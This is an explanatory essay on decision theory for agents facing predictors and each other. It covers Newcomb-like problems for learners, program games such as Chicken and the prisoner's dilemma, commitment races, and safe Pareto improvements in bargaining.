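An agent that meets the same predictor many times could learn from experience that thinking too long leads to worse outcomes, depending on what it is able to learn.

An ordinary Bayesian agent starts with a list of hypotheses, each assigning a probability to everything that might happen. It has no general guarantee of doing well if the truth is not on the list. Vanessa Kosoy and Alex Appel developed infra-Bayesianism to deal with this problem. Each of its basic hypotheses is a convex set of probability distributions, which means the set contains every mixture of its members. Such a hypothesis can describe one aspect of the world and leave the rest open. On the podcast AXRP in 2021, Kosoy gave the example of a hypothesis that every second bit in an endless sequence is zero. It doesn't constrain the other bits, which may even be impossible to compute.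 The agent looks for a policy that does well in the worst case its hypotheses allow.

Kosoy argues that agents facing predictors need incomplete hypotheses, because an agent with a complete model of its predictor could do the opposite of the forecast. She claims that infra-Bayesianism solves Newcomb's problem, counterfactual mugging and a large class of similar problems in a fully mathematical way.

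Her argument does not quite apply to agent simulates predictor, where the agent can compute the forecast, and the forecast is right because the agent doesn't want to do the opposite. An incomplete hypothesis can still help. Suppose that in each round the predictor runs the agent's program, and predicts the choice correctly unless the agent runs a computation too demanding for the predictor to follow. The agent can learn the hypothesis "if I run no demanding computation and take one box, box B is full", which guarantees it $1,000,000. It might also learn exactly how the forecast follows from its own internal state. But that hypothesis doesn't determine what the state will be, so it guarantees only the $1,000 from taking both boxes. The agent settles on taking one box and not running the predictor, because the $1,000,000 is guaranteed only if it does both of these things.

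The agent needs enough rounds to learn this, and it needs to care about later ones. Suppose the predictor fills the box in the first round and afterwards expects the agent to repeat its last choice. Taking both boxes once earns an extra $1,000 now and costs $1,000,000 in the next round. One-boxing is better if the agent values a dollar in the next round at more than a tenth of a cent now. In the last round, though, the agent has no future payoff to lose by taking both boxes. A predictor that foresees this leaves the box empty, and the same reasoning can then apply to earlier rounds.

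An agent could avoid this by practising on smaller problems while it thinks, and scoring each one separately. It could then learn that deciding early helps when a predictor with less computing power is following its reasoning. But it might learn this too late, after the predictor has stopped following.

Standard reinforcement learning has a different difficulty, which is that rewards can depend on the learner's policy as well as its action. *Reinforcement Learning in Newcomblike Environments* (Bell, Linsefors and colleagues, 2021) studies this problem for learners that estimate the value of each action and mostly take the one with the highest estimate. One of its examples is a self-driving car that other drivers cut off because they know that cars of its type are cautious.

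In their version of Newcomb's problem, the predictor responds to the probability $p$ that the agent takes one box. Full box B is worth 10 and the other box is worth 5. The predictor fills box B with probability $p$, so the expected rewards are

$$\text{one box: } 10p,\qquad \text{both boxes: } 10p+5,\qquad \text{the whole policy: } 5+5p.$$

The best policy is always to take one box, which earns 10. But whenever a learner with this policy experiments with two-boxing, it finds the box still full and gets 15. It raises its estimate of what two-boxing earns and two-boxes more often, so the predictor fills the box less often. The learner ends up always taking both boxes and earning 5.

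Bell and colleagues prove that some learners can settle only on a *ratifiable* policy, which is one where every action the policy uses has the highest expected reward, given that the learner follows that policy. The theorem covers learners that eventually almost always take the action with the highest estimated reward, and whose estimates become accurate if their policy settles down. In this version of Newcomb's problem, two-boxing is the only ratifiable policy.

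The learner may also never settle on a policy. In their version of Death in Damascus, the only ratifiable policy is to choose each city half the time. A learner that always favours one action, apart from occasional experiments, can't follow that policy, so it never converges. They also construct a three-action problem in which a more flexible type of learner fails to converge.

The theorem leaves two ways for a learner to keep one-boxing. First, if it stops experimenting early enough, it may never find out that two-boxing pays more when the box is full. This is another case where learning less is better, but the learner again has no way to know when to stop. Second, the predictor may forecast the learner's actual choices with fixed accuracy, including those made as experiments. The box is then usually empty when the learner two-boxes, so a value-based learner can learn to take one box.

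### Whether the problem is fair

*Is Agent Simulates Predictor a "fair" problem?* argues that this problem fails Yudkowsky and Soares's test of fairness, because the outcome depends on how the agent decides. The predictor can forecast only agents whose reasoning is simple enough for it to analyse. Suppose one agent returns "one box" immediately, and another returns the same answer after a calculation that the predictor can't analyse. The predictor may fill the box for the first agent and not for the second. On this view, no decision theory should have to do well here, just as none should have to do well when someone punishes agents for using it.

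One reply is to repeat the problem many times, with more computing power each time, so that both players can work out everything that happened in earlier rounds. If the predictor uses logical induction, it eventually learns any regular pattern in the agent's choices, however complicated the agent's code is. The payoff then depends only on the agent's policy, which makes the repeated problem fair. But if an agent faces the problem only once, the predictor may have no earlier rounds to learn from.

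Another reply is that there is no reason to exclude a problem that some theory could solve without doing worse elsewhere. The questioner suspected that doing well on this problem would mean doing badly on others. The reply was that a theory could have the agent first identify the type of problem and then use whichever method suits it. This is possible in principle, but the agent must identify the problem before it deduces the forecast, so it still needs to know when to stop reasoning.

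The same discussion traces the problem to a simple bargaining game, which suggests it is more than a trick against powerful agents. *Agent-Simulates-Predictor Variant of the Prisoner's Dilemma* quotes the rules from Soares and Fallenstein. A human and an agent that can simulate the human each write down a whole number from 0 to 10. If the numbers add up to 10 or less, each player receives the number they wrote, and otherwise both get nothing. The agent simulates the human to learn their number, then writes whatever remains. A human who expects this writes 9 and leaves the agent with 1. An agent that could not simulate the human might have insisted on 5.

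## Two agents that each respond to the other's reasoning

In the bargaining game where the human writes 9, only one player can simulate the other. If both can, neither has a fixed move for the other to work out. The game of Chicken is a simple example. Two drivers speed towards each other, and each can swerve or go straight. With A's payoff first, let the payoffs be:

| A's move | B swerves | B goes straight |
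|---|---|---|
| Swerve | 3, 3 | 1, 4 |
| Go straight | 4, 1 | −8, −8 |

Each driver does best by going straight if the other swerves, and by swerving if the other goes straight.

### A loop in the graph

What FDT tells driver A depends on how B's move depends on A's:

| Driver B | What A supposes about B | A's choice | A's payoff |
|---|---|---|---|
| An exact copy of A | Makes the same move as A | Swerve | 3 |
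| A brick on the accelerator | Goes straight whatever A does | Swerve | 1 |
| A program that predicts A and makes the best reply | Swerves if A goes straight, and the reverse | Go straight | 4 |

Now suppose B is another FDT agent with different code and analyses A just as A analyses B. The graph then has an arrow from A's output to B's and another from B's output to A's. If each makes the best reply to the other, either A goes straight and B swerves, or B goes straight and A swerves. Both outcomes fit the graph, and the FDT formula doesn't determine which to expect.

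Setting A's output seems to break the loop, because the do-operation cuts the arrow into it from B. A then works out that B would swerve if A went straight, so A goes straight. But if B does the same with its own output, both go straight and get −8, although each used a graph in which the other would swerve.

A better formula could not remove the whole difficulty. Suppose some theory gives a definite answer in every game. Two identical agents that follow it must do equally well in Chicken, so each gets at most 3 on average. Against a brick, the theory must recommend swerving, so the brick gets 4. Anyone who expects to meet a follower of the theory would therefore do better by sending a brick than by sending another follower.

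### Submitting a program and choosing an output

People who discuss program games often confuse two questions: which program a player should submit, and what a program should return once it is running.

A causal decision theorist can also answer the first question, and she may have good reason to submit `clique` or DupocBot. DiGiovanni (2023) points out in *Responses to apparent rationalist confusions about game / decision theory* that a CDT agent defects in a one-shot prisoner's dilemma if it can't submit such a program, but being able to submit one lets it cooperate without changing its decision theory.

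CDT and FDT disagree about what a running program should return, at least if that program deliberates. Suppose a player knows that her opponent will be FairBot, which cooperates only if it can prove that the other program does. With the earlier payoffs of 5, 3, 1 and 0, she can expect these results:

| Program submitted | Its move | FairBot's move | Her payoff |
|---|---|---|---|
| An agent that follows CDT | Defect | Defect | 1 |
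| An agent that follows FDT and has the right graph | Cooperate | Cooperate | 3 |
| Another FairBot | Cooperate | Cooperate | 3 |

A causal decision theorist would therefore not submit a program that follows CDT. She can still say that the FDT agent should defect once it is running. This is the same disagreement as in Newcomb's problem, and the payoffs in the table don't settle it.

Cooperation in program games shows that CDT can be a bad theory to build into an agent that others can read. It is weaker evidence that FDT is the right account of rational choice, since CDT also recommends submitting the programs that cooperate in these games. The theories differ more in practice when nobody could submit a program beforehand, for example when two agents meet unprepared.

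Nate Soares has argued that agents with theories like FDT will profit in such cases because they can cooperate on the spot. DiGiovanni replies that if an agent adopted the theory beforehand, a CDT agent could have committed itself to the same policy beforehand. If the agent adopts it only now, someone has to show that its reasoning is linked to the other agent's. Two agents that nominally follow the same theory may still model the problem differently or approximate the theory in different ways. The point about committing beforehand holds only if the CDT agent foresaw the situation, or at least the general kind of situation, and had some way to bind itself.

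The same distinction applies to a job interview, one of Soares's everyday examples of a Newcomb-like problem. Someone who is going to act boldly has a confident manner, and interviewers respond well to it. DiGiovanni answers that resolving to be bold before the interview causes the confident manner, so CDT recommends it too. A candidate who walks in looking shy can't undo that first impression by deciding to act boldly.

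### Who settles first

Going back to Chicken, here are two programs that a driver might submit:

```
def settled(opponent):
    return "straight"

def forecaster(opponent):
    if opponent(forecaster) == "straight":
        return "swerve"
    return "straight"
```

`forecaster` runs its opponent's code and plays the best response to the move it predicts. Against `settled`, it swerves and gets 1, while `settled` gets 4. Two copies of `settled` crash into each other, and two copies of `forecaster` never choose a move because they simulate each other forever.

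The random stop that made simulation work in the prisoner's dilemma doesn't help much here. Suppose each `forecaster` swerves with a small probability and otherwise runs its opponent and plays the best reply. The moves then alternate along the chain of simulations, because the best reply to "swerve" is "straight" and the best reply to "straight" is "swerve". Each driver runs a separate chain, and each chain is about equally likely to produce either move. The drivers therefore crash about a quarter of the time, and their average payoff is about 0.

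`settled` wins against `forecaster` because it doesn't look at its opponent. So an agent that expects to meet something like `forecaster` has a reason to commit to going straight before it works out what the other will do. *The Commitment Races problem* (Kokotajlo, 2019) calls this contest a commitment race. In its version of Chicken, the first driver to throw out the steering wheel wins. It describes agents that choose only by expected consequences as both bullies and cowards, because they make threats when they expect the victim to give in, and they give in to credible threats themselves.

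Whether an agent commits "first" here depends on which commitments each agent has learned about by the time it makes its own, not on clock time. Suppose B decides on Monday and A on Friday, but on Monday B has already worked out that A's program will go straight. A has the advantage, even though it decided four days later.

Foresight can make an agent easier to exploit for the same reason. Suppose A knows that B can't predict it and that B goes straight half the time. Going straight is then worth 0.5 × 4 − 0.5 × 8 = −2 to A, and swerving is worth 0.5 × 3 + 0.5 × 1 = 2. So A swerves, and B gets 3.5 on average. If A instead knows that B can read its program and will make the best reply, A goes straight. B then swerves and gets 1, which is 2.5 less than it got when it couldn't read A's program.

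The same thing happens in "agent simulates predictor", where an agent loses the million by computing the forecast. But policy selection, which fixes a policy after a little reasoning, can help there because the predictor has no stake in the outcome. In Chicken, both drivers may fix their policies early, and then nothing prevents a crash.

Agents would do better as a group if they all learned more before making commitments, but each gains by committing sooner. Kokotajlo worries that they will therefore commit while they still know too little. In his example, two AI systems each resolve to punish anyone who bullies them, but they define bullying differently. One defines it as demanding more than the Nash bargaining solution, which maximises the product of the two players' gains. The other defines it as demanding more than the Kalai–Smorodinsky solution, which gives each player the same fraction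 of the most it could have gained.

The Nash and Kalai–Smorodinsky solutions can divide the same goods quite differently. Suppose A and B must divide 100 units, and both get nothing if they can't agree. A values every unit equally, but B has no use for more than 50. The Nash solution gives them 50 each. The Kalai–Smorodinsky solution gives each agent two thirds of the most it could use, which is about 66.7 units for A and 33.3 for B. If A has committed itself to the Kalai–Smorodinsky solution and B to the Nash solution, they demand 116.7 units between them. Each then thinks the other is demanding more than its fair share, although both chose a respectable definition of fairness.

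Kokotajlo presents this as an informal argument and is not certain that the problem is big. He mentions a friend who, as a toddler, would threaten to hold her breath until her parents gave her candy, and he imagines how badly this could have gone if she had been able to bind herself to the threat. When he first heard of the idea of being updateless, he resolved to be so himself, and he is now glad that he couldn't make the resolution binding.

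UDT doesn't avoid the race, because adopting it amounts to making many commitments at once. An updateless agent can avoid careless commitments by doing what a wiser version of its earlier self would have wanted. But as DiGiovanni points out, two updateless drivers who both ignore what they learn about each other are playing ordinary Chicken, where they move simultaneously. With the payoffs above, going straight is better if the other driver is more than 90% likely to swerve. If each driver starts out 95% sure that the other will swerve, going straight has an expected payoff of 3.4 and swerving 2.9, so both go straight and crash. Their initial probabilities were inconsistent with each other, but neither driver reasoned incorrectly from them.

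### Refusing to reward early commitment

B could remove the incentive to settle early by going straight against any agent that did so to exploit B. If A foresees this, A gains nothing by settling early, and perhaps both swerve. FDT agents refuse to pay blackmailers for much the same reason.

This policy is expensive against opponents that can't be deterred. Let $r$ be the probability that a driver who has settled on going straight did so without considering how B would respond, like the brick. Refusing to give way to such a driver costs B 9, because it gets −8 instead of 1. With the remaining probability, the opponent would have settled only because it expected B to give way. Refusing then gains B 2, assuming that both drivers now swerve. Refusing is better when

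$$2(1-r)>9r,\qquad\text{which means}\qquad r<\tfrac{2}{11}\approx 18\%.$$

B's refusal to give way is also a commitment, and it deters A only if A considers it before committing. If A has already committed, B must either give way or crash. Some opponents may commit early to avoid learning that B would refuse.

A milder version of this policy is to commit to a fair demand and reject other demands more often the more unfair they are. For example, if two players are dividing $10 and one considers $5 fair, it can accept a demand for $6 with a probability slightly below five sixths. The other player then expects slightly less than $5 and would have done better to ask for $5. If the players honestly disagree by this much about what is fair, the deal fails only about a sixth of the time.

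The policy doesn't stop another player from committing to a large demand without considering the policy. According to DiGiovanni, it solves the whole problem only if nearly every capable agent adopts it or chooses the best reply to it. Widespread adoption requires agents to converge on one way of bargaining. But the best way depends on whom an agent has to bargain with, and agents with different histories may learn different ways. An agent that adopts the policy also can't be sure that others will choose the best reply to it, because it isn't choosing the best reply to their policies.

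Yudkowsky has proposed that when an offer fails, each player make a series of further offers, each worse for both players than the last, instead of fighting. If a player considers 100 each fair, its next offers could give it 98 and the other player 99, then 96 and 98. Eventually the two players' offers meet at a deal that wastes some value but is better than a fight. Neither player gains by starting from a more selfish idea of fairness, because each concession reduces the payoff of the player who makes it more than it reduces the other's.

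DiGiovanni accepts that this works once both players have agreed to it, but thinks some will refuse. Suppose one AI system, Clippy, is confident that another, Friendly, will back down. If Clippy agrees to the procedure, Friendly no longer has to fear a damaging conflict and may demand more, so Clippy does better by refusing. Friendly could promise not to demand more if Clippy takes part. But to check this promise, Clippy would have to know what Friendly would have demanded if Clippy had refused.

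A more optimistic essay, *Commitment Races are a technical problem ASI can easily solve* (2025), at first argued that an agent can easily resist this kind of influence by not simulating the other until it has committed itself. Within days, its author reported a potentially fatal flaw. The more modest claim that remains is that the proposed method could keep a slight clash between the two sides' commitments from turning into a disaster. This seems a better aim, since two drivers who both commit themselves before simulating each other can still crash.

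### Commitments that depend on the other's program

Conditional commitments are older than program games. *Conditional strategy equilibrium* (2021) traces the idea to Thomas Schelling's 1956 work on bargaining and to Nigel Howard, who applied it to the prisoner's dilemma in 1971. In Howard's version, only one player at a time could respond to the other's choice.

Agents that respond to each other's reasoning do well in the prisoner's dilemma because both prefer mutual cooperation to mutual defection, and each only needs assurance that the other will cooperate. In Chicken, both drivers could submit a program that swerves if the other program's text matches its own and goes straight otherwise. A driver who submits anything else then gets at most 1, the payoff for swerving while the other goes straight, so both swerving is a program equilibrium. But there is also an equilibrium in which A goes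 straight and B always swerves. A prefers that one, while B prefers that both swerve.

DiGiovanni, Clifton and Macé (2024), in *Safe Pareto Improvements for Expected Utility Maximizers in Program Games*, show how such programs can fail to coordinate. Two people each have a program that negotiates the time of a meeting. They meet only if both programs choose the same slot:

| Slot both choose | First person's payoff | Second person's payoff |
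|---|---|---|
| 1 | 3 | 1 |
| 2 | 1 | 3 |
| 3 | 1 | 1 |
| No agreement | 0 | 0 |

Each person thinks the other will probably submit a program that insists on its owner's favourite slot but gives way to any program whose code is simply "always my slot". The best reply to such a program is "always my slot", so both people submit that and never meet. Each can read the other's code perfectly, but they chose their programs before seeing it. DiGiovanni and colleagues call this a subjective equilibrium, meaning that each program is best given what its owner believes, even if those beliefs are wrong.

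The Center on Long-Term Risk, in *CLR's Safe Pareto Improvements Research Agenda* (2026), makes the same point about powerful AI systems. Credible conditional commitments could help them cooperate, but could also let them lock in incompatible demands. *Learning to Negotiate via Voluntary Commitment* (2025) also notes that requiring players to reveal their strategies or source code may be impractical.

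Revealing information can also endanger the player who reveals it. *Commitment Games with Conditional Information Disclosure* (DiGiovanni and Clifton, 2023) adapts an example about two countries in a dispute over territory. The first country offers a split without knowing whether the second has a strong army. If it thinks a strong army is unlikely, it may offer so little that a strong country would rather fight. Inspections could prevent the war, but they would also reveal a weak point that the first country could attack.

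A conditional commitment can separate these two effects. The second country allows inspections only if the first has committed to an agreed split and to leaving the weak point alone. DiGiovanni and Clifton prove that with such commitments, players can reach in equilibrium any feasible payoffs that give each player at least as much as the others could hold it to. This includes every efficient outcome, meaning one where no player can do better without another doing worse. Private information then need not cause a war, but the countries still have to agree on a split.

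### Improving the outcome of a failed bargain

Oesterheld and Conitzer proposed leaving the original bargain unchanged except for what happens when it goes badly. In a *safe Pareto improvement*, players change their programs so that, whatever the original programs would have done, nobody is worse off and in some cases someone is better off. For example, two countries that would otherwise go to war could instruct their delegates to hold a lottery for the territory, giving each country the same chance of winning as it would have had in the war.

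DiGiovanni and colleagues build such improvements from programs that can renegotiate. Each contains a default program and a rule for replacing bad outcomes, and works as follows:

1. It checks whether the other program can also renegotiate. If not, it plays its default.
2. It works out what the two default programs would do against each other.
3. If both rules replace that outcome with the same better one, it plays its part in the better outcome. Otherwise it plays its default.

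In the meeting game, both programs could choose slot 3 whenever they would otherwise fail to agree. Each person then gets 1 instead of 0, and neither has to give up a default that might win their preferred slot.

The two rules have to choose the same replacement, but one person might want to replace a clash with slot 1 and the other with slot 2, which recreates the original dispute. DiGiovanni and colleagues therefore let each program specify a set of acceptable replacements, which can depend on the other program's set. If the sets overlap, a shared rule chooses an efficient point within the overlap. A person can then accept slot 3 from a stubborn opponent while still holding out for slot 1 against one who might concede it.

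They prove that, under certain assumptions, each player always has a program that they like at least as much as any other and that guarantees them at least the lowest payoff they could get in any efficient outcome. In the meeting game, this payoff is 1 for each person. They also show that players can't guarantee themselves more in general. Using these programs prevents the worst failures, but the result doesn't determine how the players should share anything beyond that minimum.

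To see why the guarantee stops there, suppose the programs replaced a clash with a fair coin toss between slots 1 and 2, worth 2 to each person on average. Someone who would have given way and got 1 now does better by insisting. The other person then gets 2 instead of 3, so they have a reason to reject the arrangement. If the programs replace the clash with slot 3 instead, a person facing someone certain to insist gets 1 whether they insist or give way, so the arrangement gives them no reason to become more stubborn.

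If a person isn't sure that the other will insist, insisting might win the preferred slot and can't bring less than 1, so the safety net makes insisting more attractive. DiGiovanni and colleagues exclude such effects from their proof by assuming that players submit their programs simultaneously, treat their beliefs about the other's program as given, and are certain that nobody will punish them for being willing to renegotiate. These assumptions are reasonable if neither player can analyse the other before choosing a program. But if B can work out in advance that A will renegotiate, B may choose a more stubborn default, so A has a reason to decide, before B works this out, whether to renegotiate.
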